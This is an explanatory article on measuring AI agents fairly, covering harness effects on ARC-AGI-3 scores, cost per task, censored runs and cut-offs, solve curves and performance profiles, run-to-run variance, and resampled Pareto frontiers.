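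OpenAI replies that no test measures a model alone, because every test involves choices about memory and prompting. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both preserve it. A harness that discards that reasoning tests the model under conditions few users of those products will encounter. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but some models depend more than others on what it leaves out.

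According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. This rule clearly allows retained reasoning, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent whose makers adjusted it while watching its scores on the public games.

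The rule also doesn't make results from different harnesses comparable. TNW says many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3 and the published one 99.99%. The draft figure matches the result for "max" in ARC Prize's table, while the published figure is close to the result for "high". Reporting the best result from six settings will tend to overstate what the next run would achieve.

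A developer who will use the provider's memory features should look at the Provider Adapter score and its cost. A researcher who wants to know how well a model manages its own notes should look at the Standard score. Neither score measures the model alone, though readers may assume so if a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

### Accuracy and cost in other agent tasks

Kapoor and colleagues argued for showing cost beside accuracy in 2024, before these models appeared. Many agents at the time improved their results by calling a language model repeatedly. An agent that makes ten attempts and keeps one that passes a check will often beat one that makes a single attempt, so a ranking by accuracy alone favors agents that spend more.

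They also distinguished the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of running it. Suppose a tuned harness costs $1,000 to develop and then $1 per task, while a simple one costs nothing to develop and $3 per task. The tuned harness is cheaper only after 500 tasks, but a chart of cost per task shows it as cheaper from the start, as Agno's comparison does with the notes.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applied this approach on a larger scale in 2025. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including coding, web navigation and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost $1.84 each, or about $40,000 in total, which is less than ARC Prize spent on Astra's "none" setting alone. In most of the comparisons, higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy, so users often paid for extra reasoning without benefit.

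Astra's results on the Standard harness suggest the opposite, but they don't refute the earlier finding, because the models are a year apart and the tasks differ. A plausible explanation is that extra reasoning is more likely to be worthwhile when it prevents a long series of wrong actions, as in an unfamiliar game, than when the agent already knows what to do or lacks a fact it can't get by thinking. Neither set of results tests this explanation. Until someone does, users can't assume that the best reasoning effort for one task will be best for another.

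The price per token can also mislead. TNW reports that Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, but that the research firm Artificial Analysis found it only 75% more expensive per task at maximum effort. If both models read and write in the same proportions, Astra used about 30% fewer tokens. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as the model it replaced, so the older model dominates it on that index and cost per task. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Astra leads by 55 points on the Standard harness. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its index the next day, and the two models may not tie on that version.

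### Environments that don't wait

In all of the tests so far, the task doesn't change while the agent thinks, so the agent can deliberate for as long as its budget allows. In driving or trading, the situation can change during a long deliberation, and an answer that was right for the original situation may be out of date by the time the agent reaches it.

Suppose a quick decision takes one second and is right 60% of the time, while a careful one takes ten seconds and is right 95% of the time. Either decision fails if the situation changes before the agent acts.

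| Chance of a change in each second | Quick decision succeeds | Careful decision succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59% | 78% |
| 5% | 57% | 57% |
| 10% | 54% | 33% |

An agent that thinks carefully does better than a quicker one when its environment changes slowly, but worse when the environment changes fast, even if its reasoning is equally good in both. In ARC-AGI-3, the environment never changes while the agent is thinking, so the careful decision is always better unless the evaluator also counts cost. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much worse an agent would do if it had to decide quickly.

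*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests this with three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and a cooking game in which the agent works with a partner. Each game advances at a fixed pace whether or not the agent has decided. One type of agent limits its thinking so that it can respond at every step, but it has trouble with hard problems. Another thinks at length and has trouble with time pressure, since it may still be planning when the game has moved on.

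The study then combines the two in an agent called AgileThinker. A slow process plans ahead while a fast one chooses the next move, and the fast process can read the plan before it is finished. As the games become harder and faster, this agent does better than either type alone. Its advantage comes from acting on unfinished reasoning, which an agent never has to do in a game that waits for its move.

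## Cut-offs, repeated runs and performance curves

A game may wait indefinitely for an agent's next move, but the evaluator has to end the run at some point, and the choice of cut-off can decide which of two agents looks better. An agent's average results over many runs at each possible cut-off would form a curve. A single run at one cut-off gives only one point near that curve.

Psychologists faced this problem when measuring reaction times. The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* compares Amy, who is right 88% of the time and takes 422 milliseconds, with Rich, who is right 95% of the time and takes 467. Neither dominates the other. Amy may see things faster than Rich, or she may just be less cautious, since anyone can answer sooner by accepting more mistakes. The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued in 1977 that experimenters should measure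 a person's whole speed–accuracy curve, because comparing single points confuses ability with caution.

Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found that the log odds of a correct answer rise linearly with reaction time. The log odds are ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.0 for Amy and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for Rich. If both results lie on one such line, two equally able people could have produced them. Along that line, another 45 milliseconds would raise accuracy only from 95% to 98%. When accuracy is near 100%, a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in speed.

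Agents have settings of this kind too. A developer can make an agent more cautious by raising its reasoning effort or telling it to check its work, so a comparison at one setting partly measures the developer's choices.

### Unfinished runs

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A solves four in 50 actions each, and agent B solves nine in 300 actions each. Both keep trying the tasks they can't solve until the evaluator stops them. If we average only over the solved tasks, A appears six times as fast as B, although it failed most of the tasks.

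The expected running time is the number of actions in all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of solves. With a cut-off of 400, A uses 4 × 50 + 6 × 400 = 2,600 actions for four solves, or 650 per solve. B uses 9 × 300 + 400 = 3,100 actions for nine solves, or about 344 per solve.

| Cut-off | Agent A, actions per solve | Agent B, actions per solve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | no solves |
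| 200 | 350 | no solves |
| 300 | 500 | 333 |
| 400 | 650 | 344 |
| 1,000 | 1,550 | 411 |

B looks useless at cut-offs below 300 and better than A from 300 up. A solves the same four tasks in the same way in every row, but its figure is twelve times as high in the bottom row as in the top one.

Statisticians call an unfinished run censored. An evaluator who stops a run after 400 actions knows only that the agent would need more than 400 to solve the task, if it can solve it at all. Leaving such runs out of the average makes agents look faster than they are, because a cut-off removes the longest runs. If an agent needs 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 actions on five tasks, its solved runs average 150 actions with a cut-off of 250 but 300 with a cut-off of 600.

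A cut-off biases a median less. With a cut-off of 350, two of the five runs are unfinished, but both are longer than 300, so the median is still 300. This works only if the unfinished runs stay in the list. The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 is a median that leaves out players who got stuck, so it is still biased.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, justify the expected running time by imagining an agent that starts again after each failure until it succeeds. If p is the share of runs that succeed, this takes on average

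(actions in a successful run) + ((1 − p)/p) × (actions in a failed run).

For A with a cut-off of 400, this is 50 + 1.5 × 400 = 650, as before. The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, but A may never be able to solve the six tasks it failed.

Real agents' chances of success vary a lot from task to task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have solved 88% of them within five attempts, but it solved only 52.9%. It solved 15.5% of tasks five times out of five, where equal chances would give about 0.5%. Restarting would therefore help this agent much less than the formula suggests.

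COCO pools runs on different versions of a problem as if they were repetitions of one task. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls this "very questionable" and recommends at least five to ten runs on each version. The pooled figure still makes sense for a user who has plenty of tasks and can skip the hard ones. For that user, A stopped after 50 actions is the better choice, because it takes 125 actions per solve, far fewer than B takes at any cut-off.

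The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular apply the same calculation to money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* divides the cost of all attempts at a set of difficult tasks by the number of successes. The cost per success is high when the cut-off is too low for most attempts to succeed. It falls as the cut-off rises, reaches its minimum at the most economical cut-off, and climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail.

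### Curves instead of points

An evaluator can compare agents at a fixed budget, by measuring how much each achieves within 200 actions, for example, or at a fixed target, by measuring how many actions each needs to solve nine tasks out of ten. Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, while halving an error may be easy on one problem and hard on another. But a fixed target gives no figure for an agent that never reaches it, as the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026) points out in a review of such measures.

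A solve curve allows both comparisons. For each number of actions x, it shows the share of tasks that the agent solved within x actions, with unsolved tasks included in the denominator. A's curve jumps from 0 to 40% at 50 actions, and B's from 0 to 90% at 300. A vertical line across the chart compares the agents at a fixed budget, and a horizontal line compares them at a fixed target. The curves end at the cut-off, so there is no need to estimate how long the unfinished runs would have taken.

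COCO, a platform for comparing programs that search for the lowest value of an unknown function, plots its results this way. It counts how often a program evaluates the function and ignores computing time, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts actions and ignores thinking. It also gets many points from one run by recording when the program first reaches each target in a series, which has 51 targets in one example. In a game, the levels could serve as targets, so a run through six levels would give six points.

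A solve curve doesn't show which tasks an agent solved. COCO also plots a curve for an imaginary program that uses, for each problem, whichever of the 2009 entrants was best at it. This program is two to three times as fast as the best single entrant at each height of the curve, so the entrants clearly had different strengths, which their separate curves don't show.

Tasks also differ in length, and 300 actions may be quick for one and slow for another. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, therefore divide each program's time on a problem by the best time any program in the comparison achieved on it. A program's performance profile is

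ρ(τ) = the share of problems it solves within τ times the best time.

At τ = 1, a program's performance profile is the share of problems on which it was fastest, and for very large τ it is the share the program solved at all. If A's four tasks are among B's nine, A's profile is 40% at every τ, while B's rises from 50% at τ = 1 to 90% at τ = 6. Dolan and Moré note that comparing average times would mean discarding every problem on which any program failed, which is unfair to the most reliable programs.

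Performance profiles are still among the most widely used tools in the field, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026). Their weakness is that the best time depends on who is in the comparison. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, give an example with three programs and five problems, where smaller numbers are better:

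| Program | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Z is within twice the best time on three problems and Y is on only two, so Z appears to be second to X. Without X, Y is within twice the best time on all five problems and Z is still on three. X solved problems 4 and 5 so quickly that Y and Z both looked slow on them, although Y was four times as fast as Z. Gould and Scott saw the same reversal in a real study of 207 problems. They suggest repeatedly removing the best program and redrawing the profiles until only two programs remain.

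Pareto dominance doesn't have this weakness, because whether one agent dominates another doesn't depend on the other entrants. A profile relative to the human baseline would avoid it too. For ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator could plot the share of levels an agent completes within τ times the baseline, up to the official cut-off at τ = 5.

Some tasks have better and worse answers but no single moment of success. An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever the user asks and a better one if the user waits. *Computational Limits*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, plots the quality of the best answer so far against time and subtracts a penalty for waiting. In its example, it is best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units the result is worth less than the first guess. A user in less of a hurry could use the same quality curve with a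 smaller penalty.

Recording the best result so far can exaggerate progress when results are noisy. METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model and plotted each agent's best time against the money spent. The curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed improvement, but when METR timed their final versions again, neither was faster than the starting point. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect and the timing error is typically 0.5%, the best of them will look about 1.25% faster by luck alone.

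The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated the spending at which each agent's curve crosses the human one, which rises by 1% for roughly every $2,500 of labour. The crossing points ranged from $0 to $3,000, and above them people achieved more for the same money.

### How much the cut-off matters in practice

AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the best models on cyber tasks at about 2 hours with a cut-off of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher cut-off. An evaluator who used only the lower cut-off would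 underestimate both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. ARC-AGI-3 stops the agent at a multiple of the human baseline, so its limit at least grows with the length of the level.

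McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the cut-off for six models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual cut-off, tokens | New cut-off, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
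| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual cut-offs are already high. AISI reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. Most of the steep rise in the curves comes before the point where evaluators normally stop. On HealthBench, by contrast, using hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference.

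The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems per model. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough, even if the model didn't indicate which one it was. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

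More tokens don't always help, even when a curve is still rising at the cut-off. In February 2026, METR saw no clear plateau for Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness at 8 million tokens, but when it repeated the measurement with 32 million, the time horizon barely changed (METR, 2026). *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with more money and tokens. But on BOTS v1, where the agent investigates an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some weaker agents.

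To save money, evaluators often draw the whole curve from long runs, counting each run as a failure at every cut-off below the point where it succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* does this with tool calls and dollars. METR warns in its review that this curve matches one drawn from separate runs at each cut-off only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the limit it expects.

Curves from long runs can make careful explorers look worse at low cut-offs than they would if they knew the limit. At the six-switch panel, the careful player needed 13 presses because six of them tested the switches. If the evaluator later cuts this run off at ten presses, the player fails. But a player who knew about the ten-press limit from the start could have skipped the tests and had a chance of finishing in nine.

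### Differences between runs

The same agent can get very different results on the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. Liew's agent AERA solved between one and four games per run across eight runs with unchanged settings.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores over all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose the most likely next word, didn't make the runs identical. Many papers report improvements of two or three points based on one run of each agent, and differences that small could come from this variation alone.

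In these results, an agent's scores typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Detecting a difference of 1.3 points, the gap between Astra's "high" and "max" settings, would take about 21 runs of each setting, but ARC Prize ran each only once.

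Repeated runs also can't make up for having too few tasks. For the agent that solved 34.4% of tasks, the uncertainty about its score on new tasks of the same kind is about 2.1 points after one run. Unlimited runs on the same 500 tasks would reduce this only to about 1.5 points. With ten tasks, the uncertainty is much larger. Agent B solved nine and agent A solved four, but the difference just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance (Fisher's exact test gives 5.7%). Hansen and colleagues note that four successes in 15 are not significantly better than none.

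### Frontiers drawn from noisy results

An agent's true position on a chart of two measures is uncertain along both axes. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 tasks six times each with the same harness. Within a task, the standard deviation averaged 18.8% of the mean for quality and 25.6% for cost.

The two errors are often related. A run that stops early costs little and achieves little, so a harness can look economical because it often fails. Separate intervals for quality and cost don't show this relationship. Also, if each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both do is only about 90%. A joint confidence region, usually drawn as a tilted ellipse around the agent's average, avoids both problems.

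Qian and colleagues use resampling to decide whether a changed harness is really better. They give each run a random weight, apply it to both the run's quality and its cost, and recalculate both averages. They repeat this many times and keep the new harness if it improves one measure in a large enough share of the repetitions without making the other much worse.

Resampling can also test a whole frontier. The evaluator draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, the evaluator resamples each agent's runs in the same way. The evaluator then recalculates every agent's results and finds the new frontier. After thousands of repetitions, the evaluator can report how often each agent was on the frontier. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026)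 resamples questions and then runs in this way, using the same questions for all models in each repetition so that an easy draw doesn't favour one of them.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of ways to shorten a model's reasoning, resampled its test examples 10,000 times. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, exactly the same set of methods formed the frontier in only 30.8% of the repetitions. But one method, TokenSkip, was on the frontier in 99.8% of them, and the unshortened baseline in 91.2%. Reporting how often each method is on the frontier is more informative than listing the frontier's members.

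An uncertainty band that has 95% coverage at each point usually covers the whole curve less than 95% of the time. With independent errors at ten points, the band would contain the true curve at all ten only about 60% of the time. *PACE* (2026), which compares teams of models with repeated sampling from one model, widens its bands until they cover the whole curve at least 95% of the time.

Lucky runs are more likely than unlucky ones to land on a frontier, because an agent is placed there when its measured results are better than its rivals'. Suppose ten agents are identical, and their measured scores and costs differ only by chance. If the errors in score and cost are unrelated, about three of the ten will form a frontier on average. Among those, the more expensive agents will have higher scores, so the chart will show a trade-off that doesn't exist. If the true score is 50% and each agent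 attempts 100 unrelated tasks once, the highest of the ten scores will be about 58%.

Resampling doesn't fully correct for this, because it starts from the same lucky results. A new set of runs for the agents on the frontier does correct for it, and requires fewer runs than repeating the whole comparison. METR's repeated timings worked this way.

Evaluators can also change the rule for which options count as part of the frontier. *Which Model for Which Role?* uses a lower bound for each option's quality and an upper bound for its cost, which makes it harder for an option with little evidence to get onto the frontier by luck. *Natural Language Query to Configuration for Retrieval Agents* (2026) keeps every option within a set tolerance of the frontier to reduce the risk of losing good ones. The cautious rule suits someone choosing an agent to use now, and the tolerant one suits someone deciding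 which agents to test further.

Statistical tests of score gaps can save a lot of money. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified Mini, the leading agent cost $170.78, while another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower. That gap is seven of the 48 tasks the two had in common, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* finds it too small to be statistically clear. This doesn't show that the agents are equally good, but a buyer should test the cheaper one further before paying five times as much.

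### What to publish

AISI asks evaluators to publish the limits they impose on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell a weak model from a run that ended too soon. To let readers repeat the comparisons above, an evaluator should publish:

- every cut-off, and whether the agent knew about it
- the number of actions and the cost of each run, what it completed, and whether it ended because the agent succeeded, gave up, crashed or reached a cut-off
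- the solve curve up to the cut-off
- the number of runs per task, including retries and discarded runs
- the uncertainty of each measure and, if there is a frontier, how often each agent stays on it under resampling
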